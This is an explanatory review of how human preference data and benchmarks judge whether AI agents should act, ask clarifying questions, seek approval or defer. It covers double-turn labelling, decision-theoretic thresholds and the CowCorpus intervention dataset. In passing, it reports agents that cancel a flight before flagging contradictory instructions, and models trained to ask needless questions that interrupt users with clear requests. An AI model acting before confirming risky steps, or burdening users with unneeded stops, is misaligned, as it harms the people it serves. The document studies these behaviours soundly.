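# Preference data on when AI agents should ask, defer or seek permission before acting

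## What people are asked to judge, and when

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a user by operating other software. It can send messages, edit files or spend money, and before each step it can go ahead or involve the user. Preference data are recorded human judgements about which of several agent behaviours is better, and developers use them to train and test agents. The judgements come from surveys, ratings of conversations, permission settings and logs of what people click. Good data on when an agent should involve its user are harder to collect than data on, say, the quality of a summary, because the value of an interruption depends on what would have happened without it.

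### Four ways to handle one request

Suppose a user types "clean up my inbox" to an agent with access to 6,000 emails. The agent can act on its own reading of the request, for example by archiving every newsletter. If it doesn't know what the user wants, it can ask a clarifying question, such as "Should old mail go to the archive or the bin?" If it has already chosen a specific action, it can show an approval prompt, which asks permission to take that action, such as "Permanently delete 1,240 newsletters from before 2025?" Or it can defer, which means leaving a decision to the user instead of proposing or taking an action. For example, it might report that newsletters make up a fifth of the inbox and let the user decide what to do with them.

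A clarifying question seeks missing information about the goal, whereas an approval prompt seeks permission for a chosen action, which an agent may need even when it knows every relevant fact. The two look much the same on a screen, since both stop the work until someone replies. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short test scenarios for agents, contrasts "Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?" with "May I permanently delete this file?" *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes the same distinction. In its example, the instruction "give Sarah a bonus" leaves open which Sarah, how much and why. Once the user has supplied these details, the agent has a valid payroll change to make but may still lack the authority to make it. In that case, it should name the exact change and wait for explicit approval.

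In practice, questions often combine a request for permission with a request for information. Pochampally had models work through tasks with simulated tools and gave the same fixed approval whenever a model stopped to ask a question. Of 120 questions that asked only for permission, 117 led to the action. The action followed 75.0% of questions that mixed permission with a request for information, but only 33.3% of questions about timing, because "yes" doesn't answer a question like "now or tonight?" A log that stores only the user's "yes" omits what kind of question it answered, so preference data should include the question too.

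Deferring has had less attention. The four responses in DelegationBench are to act, ask permission, request a missing fact and refuse. The nearest match in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's scheme is a handoff, in which the agent passes the decision to a person and explains what it tried, which condition it could not meet and what the person now has to decide. They reserve the handoff mainly for cases that a question or a quick check cannot resolve. Deferring can also be the right first choice, for example when a user wants to decide which old letters from friends to keep.

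People do not sort situations into these categories very consistently. Three computer-science students independently labelled all of Pochampally's scenarios. They reached a majority on 149, 70 of them by two to one. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was .543 for whether the agent should act at all and .437 for the choice among all four responses. Three students are a small group and the scenarios were invented, but it is plausible that people agree more easily on whether an agent should stop than on what it should stop for.

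### How a comparison trains a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can respond to a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores each response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

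A single record, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, holds a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. For the inbox, x is the user's request, and the two responses might be a report that the agent has archived the newsletters and a question about what to do with them. A person picks one. The most common reward model then uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers y⁺:

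P(y⁺ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))

Here r is the score. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, and a single label shows only which score should be higher. If a labeller prefers asking first to deleting immediately, the label is the same whether a wrong deletion would lose the user ten minutes of work or a week's. Many labels on the same pair would show how widely people share the preference, but not how much is at stake.

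How much of the conversation the labeller sees matters even more. In an ordinary comparison, the labeller sees the conversation so far and two candidates for the next reply. They can judge a finished answer immediately, but the value of a question depends on the user's reply, which doesn't exist yet. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) argue that this can lead labellers to prefer complete but presumptuous answers, and speculate that this is why language models so often guess at a user's meaning.

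Some older evidence suggests the same. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) found that 13.77% of preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected responses. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because UltraFeedback is synthetic (a language model supplied the ratings) and the count covers questions of every sort. The paper also examined small models that other researchers had trained on real human feedback. Preference training reduced their combined use of clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements by an average of 7.0% with one training algorithm and 12.1% with another. These results fit Zhang and colleagues' suspicion but don't prove that the labellers' narrow view was the cause, and the models are several generations old.

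Agent benchmarks can also favor acting over checking, even when no human labels are involved. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point to tests that score only the final state of a database. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same credit as one that checked, but checking uses extra turns, so the agent that checks may run out of steps.

### Before, during and after

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues delayed the judgement. An annotator first answers the agent's question, then sees the reply that follows, and then says which first response was better. The annotators were simulated, so the study shows what such labels can teach a model but not what people would choose. The idea still applies to any agent. People can judge at three different times whether it should have asked, and they have different information each time.

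Data collectors can record stated preferences before an agent acts. These are what people say they want it to do, such as "Always ask before deleting mail", in a survey, a vignette or a setting chosen in advance. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, describes several that offer a fixed menu like a mobile phone's, with options such as "Always", "Once" and "Never". People who pick from such a menu aren't judging a particular email, so they have to imagine both the mistakes the agent might make and the tedium of a prompt for every deletion.

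Revealed preferences are what people's choices while using an agent suggest they want. For example, a user might approve a deletion after two seconds or stop the agent halfway through a task. The user experiences a real interruption but doesn't yet know the result. These choices are hard to interpret. Michael and Roesner note that users often grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them. A click made in that state may show only that the user wanted to get rid of the prompt.

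An after-outcome judgement is made once the result of an agent's choice is known. For example, a user whose agent deleted some newsletters has found out whether they included a plane ticket. Unlike a survey respondent, the user does not have to guess at the loss. But they also know something the agent could not have known, and they may judge the same choice differently after an error.

Agents, too, can act differently from how they judge. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and asked what should happen next, then gave them the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model turned to the user less often when carrying out the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in 47.5% of its judgements and 4.2% of its tasks. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, the tasks never mentioned permission. Still, a developer who trains an agent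 on judgements of proposed actions cannot assume that it will be as cautious when it acts.

### When a prompt is worth the interruption

None of these judgements settles by itself whether the agent was right to ask. For that one needs a standard, and the usual one comes from decision theory. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set it out in 1999 for LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read the email a user had just opened and offered to schedule a meeting. From the text of the message LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help. It could then do nothing, ask the user or go ahead. Horvitz assigns each option one value for the case where the user wants the help and another for the case where the user does not, and weights the two by their probabilities. For acting, this gives:

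expected value of acting = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

Asking and doing nothing have equations of the same form. Acting unasked is usually the best option when the user wants the help and the worst when the user does not, with asking in between in both cases. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is low, ask when p is in the middle range and act when p is high.

A simpler rule follows from these equations if one leaves out the option of doing nothing. Let a correct action cost the user nothing and a wrong one cost L minutes of repair. Let a prompt cost c minutes whether or not the action was correct, and let it always prevent the error. This c is the interruption cost, the time and attention that a question or prompt takes from the user. If q is the probability of error, acting costs q × L minutes on average and asking costs c, so the agent should ask when

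q × L > c

Suppose the agent has picked out a batch of newsletters to delete, and there is a 2% chance that the batch contains something the user needs. If fixing the mistake would take 40 minutes, the expected loss is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 minutes. A one-minute prompt would take more time than it saves, so the agent should go ahead. If the fix would take 400 minutes, the expected loss is 8 minutes and the prompt is well worth the minute it takes. Over fifty such batches, the agent would make one mistake on average, and preventing it would take 50 minutes of prompts. That is longer than a 40-minute fix but much shorter than a 400-minute one.

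The agent is equally confident in both cases, so a rule based only on confidence would treat them alike even though the damage differs. Pochampally makes the same point with the instruction to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable reading of that instruction, but permanently deleting it is harder to justify.

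The arithmetic assumes that the user always catches the error when the prompt appears, but people who approve a coding agent's commands often miss errors. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), a newer paper on clarifying questions, states a similar assumption, that the human's answers are correct.

Current versions of the rule estimate the benefit of asking case by case. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer to a question under each, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if that improvement is greater than a set penalty for asking. In a test on household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model specially trained to ask, and asked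 about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct the assistant after it had acted, the advantage of asking first often disappeared. Language models played the users throughout, so the test shows that the calculation works with the penalties the researchers chose, but not what those penalties should be for real people.

Preference data would have to supply the probability of an error, the loss it would cause and the burden of interrupting the user. Estimating the probability requires the results of ordinary actions as well as those that led to complaints. Estimating the loss requires reports of what it took to repair the damage. Minutes of repair may be the wrong unit for an irreversible action, whose effects cannot be undone or can be undone only with far more effort or money than the action took.

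The burden of an interruption seems the easiest of the three to measure, and it has more parts than the single minute in the example. Wang and colleagues count the disturbance of the notification, the time spent answering and the delay to the task while the question waits. If the user checks in during one period in ten, an agent with nothing else to do waits ten periods on average for a reply that may take seconds to write. An agent with other work to do loses less time, which can be a reason to ask earlier. Where one person oversees several agents, each question may also delay the other agents. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of clarification in long tasks, counts both delay and interruption as drawbacks of asking, and cites a 2004 experiment by Adamczyk and Bailey in which people's results depended on when the interruption came.

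LookOut already used two kinds of human judgement. Users could set the thresholds for asking and acting themselves, and the program kept learning from whether they opened the calendar soon after reading a message. A threshold, however, gives only the ratio between the harm of an error and the burden of a prompt. Under the simple rule, a user who wants the agent to be 97.5% sure before it acts considers an error forty times as bad as a prompt. That could mean a one-minute prompt and a 40-minute repair, or a ten-second prompt and a repair of just under seven minutes. A "should have asked" label gives even less information, because it records only that one person, on one occasion, judged the expected loss to be larger than the burden of the interruption. Without the quantities behind that judgement, nobody can tell whether the same label should apply when the next batch of newsletters goes to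 the Trash instead.

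## Clarifying questions rated before and after the user answers them

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues introduced the delayed judgements described earlier. They called these judgements double-turn preferences because each one covers two turns by the model, its question and its reply to the user's answer. Their experiments use short factual questions, so no agent edits a file or sends a message, and a wrong answer does no lasting damage.

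### Why a guess looks better than a question

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) uses the query "Who played Annie?" as an example of ambiguity, since different actresses had the role in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. If one model replies "Aileen Quinn", who starred in the 1982 film, and another replies "Which version do you mean?", a rater who was thinking of the 1982 film sees a correct answer next to a reply that contains no answer. A rater with no version in mind can look up Quinn, find that she did play Annie, and judge the replies the same way. Only a rater who wanted a different version has a reason to choose the question, and that rater still has to trust the model to get the name right on its next turn.

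Raters who see only the first reply also can't easily tell a good question from a useless one. All three versions were made for the screen, so the answer to "Do you mean on screen or on stage?" wouldn't help the model tell which one the user means, but the question looks as sensible as "Which version do you mean?" To notice the difference, the rater would have to imagine the user's answer and then the model's response to it.

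Chatbots behaved much as one would expect after training on such ratings. In May 2024, Zhang and colleagues asked three of them who the highest paid football player was. GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, Claude 3 Sonnet named Kylian Mbappé, and Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback. None asked which sport the user meant. Their answers don't show that the ratings caused this behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues did not test how human raters choose between a question and a guess.

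### From candidate replies to a label

The procedure starts with one query and several candidate replies, some of them direct answers and some clarifying questions. Each annotator has their own reading of the query. They answer every clarifying question according to that reading, and the model then writes its next reply for that annotator. Finally, the annotator checks whether this last reply gave them what they wanted. A direct answer has no second turn, so they check it as it stands. The score of each candidate is the share of annotators whose need it met:

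score = (annotators who got the right final answer) / (all annotators)

Suppose three annotators type "Who played Annie?", each meaning a different version, and the model names the wrong actress for the 1999 version even after the annotator specifies it.

| Candidate reply | Wants 1982 | Wants 1999 | Wants 2014 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aileen Quinn" | right | wrong | wrong | 1/3 |
| "On screen or on stage?" | right | wrong | wrong | 1/3 |
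| "The 1982, 1999 or 2014 version?" | right | wrong | right | 2/3 |

The question about versions ranks above the other two candidates. The question about screen and stage ties with the direct answer, because the model still answers "Aileen Quinn" for everyone when the reply is "on screen". Zhang and colleagues break such ties in favour of the direct answer, so that models do not learn to ask useless questions. They then use the ranking to form pairs of preferred and rejected replies for ordinary preference training.

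The score also takes minority preferences into account, whereas the usual practice is to keep only the majority's choice. If two of the three annotators had wanted the 1982 film, a majority vote on the first replies could easily have gone to "Aileen Quinn". Under double-turn scoring, that reply would get 2/3, less than a question that led all three to the right name.

Zhang and colleagues simulated the annotators using two existing datasets, although people could do all of this work. NQ-Open contains real Google searches, with answers that up to five annotators found in Wikipedia. For AmbigQA, annotators reviewed a subset of those searches, judged about 56% of them ambiguous and supplied answers for the other interpretations. Each distinct answer represented one simulated user. A language model wrote that user's reply to the clarifying question, and an exact match between the model's final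 answer and the recorded one replaced a person's judgment.

The simulated users had an unrealistic advantage because the language model that wrote their replies could see the answer they were supposedly looking for, which a real user wouldn't know. In one training example, the query is "who wrote ob la di ob la da" and the clarifying question is "Are you asking about the primary composer or the cowriter?" A user who doesn't know that the song has two credited writers cannot usefully answer that. In the tests, Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still contain clues that a real user would not have.

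### What the models learned

The main test used 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, with 3.7 accepted answers on average. Zhang and colleagues trained three small models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) to ask a clarifying question every time. They scored the models with F1, which compares a model's answers with the accepted ones and penalises wrong and missing answers. An answer counted only if it went to the simulated user who wanted it.

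The paper also ranks the same candidate questions with Starling, an existing reward model that scores a reply without using the turns that follow. F1 was 32.8 with double-turn labels and 28.3 with Starling's rankings for Llama 2, 36.5 and 30.9 for Llama 3, and 33.9 and 29.5 for Gemma. The paper reports this as a gain of 4 to 5%.

These gains are good evidence that a model learns to ask better questions when its training takes the next turn into account. They are weaker evidence about the bias against questions, because both rankings compared clarifying questions only with each other, not with direct answers. Starling's developers also trained it with AI feedback, so the comparison provides little evidence about how human raters judge questions.

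Surprisingly, asking also helped when the query had only one accepted answer. On those queries, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. But the simulated replies may have given away clues, which would also explain the improvement, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

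A second set of models could choose between asking and answering. The paper reports that they made this choice 3% more accurately than existing methods, but the result depends on what counts as a correct choice. Under one measure, answering directly is correct if the query was unambiguous and the model's own answer would have been right. The Llama 2 version scored 61.9% on this measure, compared with 57.7% for a separate classifier trained to predict when to ask and 55.4% for a random choice that asked equally often. On the other measure, agreement with the human labels in AmbigQA, the classifier scored 59.0%, the Llama 2 version 53.7% and random choice 52.1%.

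The two measures differ because double-turn labels teach a model when a question would improve its own final answer, not what people find ambiguous. If a model can't name any of the actresses who played Annie, finding out which version the user means won't help it, so the labels don't favour asking. Recognising when a question would improve the answer is arguably the more useful skill for an agent, as long as a wrong guess does little damage. But an agent about to delete one of two folders should probably ask which one, even if it often misunderstands the reply.

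### The effort of answering

Double-turn labels record whether people got what they wanted, but not how much work it took them. Suppose nine out of ten people who ask about Annie mean the 2014 film. Naming its star directly scores 0.9. Asking which version they mean scores 1.0 if the model then gets every name right, so asking scores higher even though nine people have to type a reply to get the name they would have got anyway. Under the rule that an agent should ask when the expected loss is larger than the burden of interrupting the user, double-turn labels set that burden to almost zero. "Which year?" and "Could you find last year's contract and paste in clause 12?" also get the same score if they lead to the same final answers.

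Zhang and colleagues recognise that questions burden users, so they break ties in favour of answering and report how many turns each model takes. However, the tie-break removes only questions that gain nothing. The Llama 2 model that could choose whether to ask answered 44% of queries directly and reached an F1 of 24.3, while the one that always asked reached 32.8. Whether sparing people those questions is worth the loss in accuracy depends on how much they mind being asked, which can't be measured with simulated users.

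One remedy is to subtract a penalty from every question's score. With a penalty of 0.2, the direct answer wins by 0.9 to 0.8 when nine people in ten mean the 2014 film. In the earlier example, where the three readings are equally common, the question about versions still wins by 0.47 to 0.33. But someone has to choose the penalty. A value of 0.2 means that five questions are as bad as one wrong answer, which may be about right for trivia but is far too high for wire transfers. A later training method by Berant and colleagues (2025) includes an adjustable penalty of this kind, but a developer still needs a reason to choose a particular value.

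Human annotators could supply that reason. They would have to read the question, find the information and write a reply, so they would know how much effort it took. They could then say whether the better answer was worth that effort, which can't be determined from the final answer or the number of turns. Recording this would add one more click to Zhang and colleagues' procedure.

### Tests of asking in 2025 and 2026

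Su and Cardie gave 1,000 AmbigQA queries to ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5. Asked to judge whether a query was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When they had to answer the queries, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

Su and Cardie describe this as a gap between what models recognise and what they do, and suspect that training rewards complete answers. The gap is probably smaller than measured. Most of the models also called many clear queries ambiguous, so part of their success came from a general tendency to give that label. In the other condition, the models were told to answer the question, which gave them little encouragement to ask for clarification.

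Newer models ask much more in at least one test. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured six model behaviours that they consider important for people's control over their own lives, including asking clarifying questions. They wrote 500 requests for each behaviour with the help of a language model. The requests that test clarifying questions leave out a crucial piece of information. Each reply starts with ten points and loses some for each fault, for example four if its questions miss the most important gap.

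The 25 models averaged 24.2%, but their scores varied widely. GPT-5 scored 81.4% in its thinking mode and Grok 4 scored 78.3%, whereas GPT-4o scored 0.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 1.1% in its June 2024 version to 66.9% in the October version, but the October version's score fell after almost any addition to the request, even a word limit. GPT-4.1 scored 35.3%, although no model in Su and Cardie's study asked about more than roughly one in twenty trivia queries. How often a model asks therefore depends heavily on the kind of request, so a single overall rate means little.

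HumanAgencyBench also measured whether models leave important life decisions to the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 80.5% on this but only 8.7% on asking clarifying questions, while Grok 4 scored 14.2% and 78.3%. A developer who trains a model to ask more questions therefore can't expect it to leave more decisions to the user as well.

A high score for asking is not always good. Every request in that part of the benchmark lacks something important, so a model can't lose points for asking needless questions about clear requests. Sturgeon and colleagues note that experienced users may know their request is vague and still prefer an immediate useful reply, and they advise developers not to treat the scores as a target.

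*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing agents that use tools on pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ by a single detail, and the agent should carry out one but ask or refuse in the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always asks scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. Some agents raised a problem only after they had acted. For instance, an agent might cancel a flight and then point out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory, which is too late to help the traveller.

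### Training models to ask

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, tried to improve on a simple preference between two replies. They built AskBench by removing details from existing exam questions and listing what was missing. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain becomes "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" A language model plays the user, reveals only the details the tested model asks for, and judges the final answer.

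Zhao and colleagues also used such lists to train a 7-billion-parameter model. At each turn before the last, the model received 1.0 points for a question that covered every missing detail, 0.8 for one that covered some of them, −0.8 for one that covered none and −2.0 for answering too early. After training, it obtained every listed detail in 67.9% of the dialogues it finished, up from 21.4%. Its final answers were correct in 61.5% of cases, up from 33.2%.

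Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained all the details in only 12.4% of its dialogues, and GPT-4.1 in 11.8%. Yet Gemini answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, so it must have been right without the full list in over 40% of cases. This suggests that the lists contain details a good answer doesn't need. A model trained to collect all of them will ask for more than it should.

There are signs of this in the results. On a separate set of agent tasks, the trained model asked for clarification on 94.1% of the vague ones, up from 64.7% before training. But it went straight ahead with only 62.5% of the clear ones, down from all of them. The set seems to be very small (the percentages for clear tasks are all consistent with a total of eight tasks), so the exact figures don't mean much. Still, one would expect more questions after training, since the scoring rewards useful questions and doesn't penalize taking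 up the user's time. Zhao and colleagues accept the extra questions as a trade-off and suggest adjusting it to how burdensome interaction is.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, object that double-turn labels give only a binary signal. A question either beats the alternative or it doesn't, however much it helped. Their method, CIGAsk, instead measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct answer:

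information gain = ln P(correct answer, with the user's reply) − ln P(correct answer, without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3 to get a reward of 0.42. Suppose a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. Asking "Which period are you asking about?" gets the year, while "Could you provide more context?" might only lead the user to repeat the request, which gains almost nothing.

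Li and colleagues use information gain to teach a model what to ask. To teach it when to ask, they add 0.3 to the reward if the model asks about an ambiguous query, and subtract 0.3 if it answers such a query without asking or asks about a clear one. In tests on questions about financial tables, their 7-billion-parameter model trained with both rewards asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous queries and 26.0% of the clear ones. Without the second reward, it asked about only 17.1% of the ambiguous ones, so the model learned when to ask mostly from labels marking which queries people consider ambiguous.

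Only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, then out of 1,000 queries the model would ask a clarifying question on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 (26%) of the 840 clear ones. About three-fifths of its questions would interrupt users whose requests were already clear.

People supplied some of the judgements in all this work, but rarely the ones that matter most here.

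| Work | What people judged | What language models did |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Which answers a query can have | Wrote the user's replies |
| Su and Cardie | Which queries are ambiguous | Sorted replies into answers, questions and refusals |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | 900 replies, as a check on the judge | Wrote the requests and scored every reply |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether a sample of tasks was well designed | Wrote the tasks and judged the agents' final messages |
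| Zhao and colleagues | None of the scored dialogues | Removed the details, played the user and judged the answers |
| Li and colleagues | Which queries are ambiguous | Played the user and measured the information gain |

In none of these studies did a person answer a model's question and then say whether it had been worth answering.

### How far people disagree

There might be no single correct label, even with human raters. In the check on HumanAgencyBench, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 replies, with about five ratings for each. Individual raters agreed only weakly with the average of the others, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .320. OpenAI's o3, which scored the benchmark, agreed better with the average human rating, at .583. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as support for using a model as judge. But the figures cover all six behaviours together, and an average hides the differences between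 people. A judge that matches the average would suit neither group if half of the people wanted a question and half wanted an immediate answer.

Larger datasets of human preferences show the same kind of disagreement. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two such datasets. In MultiPref, where four people judged each pair of replies, raters disagreed about which was better in 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people judged each pair, they disagreed in 24%. These figures leave out pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference.

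The researchers examined samples of the disputed pairs to find out why. In 20% of the MultiPref sample and 22% of the HelpSteer2 sample, one cause was that the request was underspecified and the two replies were based on different valid readings of it. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One model described itself as a database server, and the other showed a command prompt and waited for input. If the samples are typical, such disputes affect roughly 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2.

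A clarifying question could have satisfied both groups of raters in these cases, but the usual processing hides them. Developers often keep only the majority's choice, and the original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement. Standard reward models could not distinguish disputed pairs from ones on which people agreed, scoring 0.458 for MultiPref and 0.482 for HelpSteer2 (0.5 is chance). A model trained to predict the whole spread of ratings scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

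Publishing the individual votes would help, but developers couldn't tell from the votes alone when an agent should ask. The most common cause of disagreement was the length of the replies, which played a part in 38% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Few users would want an agent to stop and ask how long its answer should be. Raters would therefore also have to give reasons for their choices, so that developers can distinguish differences in taste from different interpretations of the request.

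In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues used a language model as a judge to score replies to underspecified requests. Replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for replies that covered several readings at once. In a popular benchmark of chatbot conversations, they also found six cases in which one model had asked for clarification about such a request, and the judge marked that model down in five of them. Six cases are very few, but a developer who relies on such a judge may end up training models not to ask.

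The judge's preference makes some sense for factual questions. A reply that lists all three actresses who played Annie serves every user without asking them anything, and double-turn labelling, as Zhang, Knox and Choi tested it, didn't allow for such a reply. An agent can similarly draft two versions of an email and let the user pick, but not once it has to send one of them.

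## CowCorpus: recording when users step in

For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected CowCorpus, a dataset of 400 web-browsing sessions in which users could pause, correct or take over from an agent at any point without being asked. These interventions have an advantage over the ratings of simulated users because they come from real people who were watching the agent, saw something they disliked and acted. The researchers trained models on the dataset to predict when a user would step in, so that an agent could ask at those moments instead.

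### Twenty people and a browsing agent

Twenty people each did 20 tasks with an agent in their own Chrome browser. Ten tasks were the same for everyone and came from Mind2Web, an existing benchmark. They included finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000 and checking what a shop would pay for a used video game. Each person chose the other ten. One participant looked up the price of the latest Honda SUV, and another had the agent find a television series and play the first episode. The participants were 20 to 30 years old, and most used AI several times a day. They earned $10 for 60 to 90 minutes of work.

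The agent was CowPilot, a browser extension running on GPT-4o and described in *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025). Before each step, CowPilot highlights the button or text field it is about to use and gives its reason. The suggestion stays on the screen for at most five seconds, and then the agent goes ahead unless the user objects. Users can pause the agent, do any number of steps by hand and press a button to let it resume. For each step, the extension logs the time, a snapshot of the page and whether the user or the agent acted.

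Supervision of this kind can help a weak agent substantially. On 27 benchmark tasks, Ou and colleagues found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 48% of attempts alone and 95% when a person supervised it and did about one step in seven. However, three of the researchers played the user, and they knew the agent better than most people would.

Guo and colleagues report that CowCorpus contains 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps. But they also report that people averaged 1.6 steps per standard task and 0.9 per self-chosen task, which would total only about 500 human steps over 400 sessions. The larger figure may include raw clicks and keystrokes that CowPilot later merges into single actions, but that is a guess.

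### Why people stepped in

Participants explained their interventions after each task, and Guo and colleagues sorted the explanations into three kinds. People often stepped in to correct an error. In one session the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product, and in others it repeated a useless click until the user stepped in.

Other interventions concerned preferences. Sometimes the agent overlooked a stated condition, such as shoes "under $100". In other cases the user hadn't stated the condition, as when people asked for toothpaste and often didn't mention a brand until they saw the agent was about to choose the wrong one.

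People also helped the agent with pages it couldn't manage, such as those with captchas or awkward drop-down menus. Guo and colleagues also put in this category cases where the user took over before the agent could make a mistake, especially an irreversible one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer agents presumably get stuck less often, so the same study today might find a larger share of interventions about preferences.

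### Four measures and four groups

To compare participants, Guo and colleagues calculated four numbers for each one. Suppose that in a ten-step session, the agent takes steps 1 to 4, the user takes over for steps 5 and 6, the agent continues with steps 7 to 9, and the user finishes with step 10.

| Measure | Definition | In this session |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Interventions divided by all steps | 2/10 = 0.20 |
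| Intensity | The user's steps divided by the agent's steps | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Position | Average place of the user's steps, where 1 is the end of the session | (0.5 + 0.6 + 1.0)/3 = 0.70 |
| Handback rate | Share of interventions after which the agent acts again | 1/2 = 0.50 |

Each measure pools all of a person's sessions. Guo and colleagues used the k-means algorithm to sort people with similar measurements into four groups. Hands-off users rarely stepped in. Collaborative users stepped in selectively and fairly early, and usually gave control back. Takeover users stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves. Hands-on users stepped in often, did many steps themselves and took turns with the agent.

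These groups are plausible, but they average only five people each. The algorithm also returns however many groups the researcher requests, in this case four, so the result doesn't show that users naturally fall into four types. The choice of tasks may also have affected the grouping. Someone who picked ten websites with awkward menus would have had to help more often and could look hands-on for that reason alone. Everyone did the same standard tasks, so it would be worth checking whether the same groups appear when only those tasks are counted.

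### Predicting the next intervention

At each step of a session in the prediction task, a model receives the history so far, the current page and the agent's proposed action. It must choose between asking the user and letting the agent continue. Asking is correct if the real user stepped in at that point, and continuing is correct otherwise.

Guo and colleagues trained two openly available models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, on 1,247 steps and tested them on another 251. Training raised Gemma's accuracy from 23.9% to 85.3% and LLaVA's from 18.3% to 81.7%. The paper reports these gains of 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points as its main result on prediction.

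The gains look much smaller next to a rule that never asks. Users stepped in at only 37 of the 251 test steps, so a model that always lets the agent continue is also right 85.3% of the time. The published precision and recall make it possible to reconstruct the counts:

| | Steps where it would ask | Interventions caught, of 37 | Correct, of 251 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before training | 222 | 34 | 60 |
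| Gemma after training | 16 | 8 | 214 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 214 |

Before training, Gemma would have asked at almost every step. Training mostly lowered that rate to reflect how seldom people step in, and the trained model missed 29 of the 37 interventions. It did learn something about timing, though the evidence is only eight correct predictions. Half of its 16 questions came at the right step, compared with about one in seven for questions asked at random.

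Accuracy also ignores how far off a wrong prediction was. Guo and colleagues therefore introduced the Perfect Timing Score, which gives a lower score for false alarms the further they come before the real intervention:

score = σ(h − 0.2 × Σd²) / σ(1)

Here h is 1 if the model flags the step where the user stepped in and 0 otherwise, and d is the number of steps from each earlier false alarm to the intervention. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the one in the Bradley–Terry formula. Dividing by σ(1), which is 0.731, gives a perfect prediction a score of 1.

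Suppose the user steps in at step 6 and the model flags steps 4 and 6. Then h is 1 and d is 2, so the expression in brackets is 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2. Since σ(0.2) is 0.550, the score is 0.550/0.731 = 0.75. Other predictions for the same session give:

| Steps flagged | Expression in brackets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.8 | 0.42 |
| 5 only | −0.2 | 0.62 |
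| None | 0 | 0.68 |

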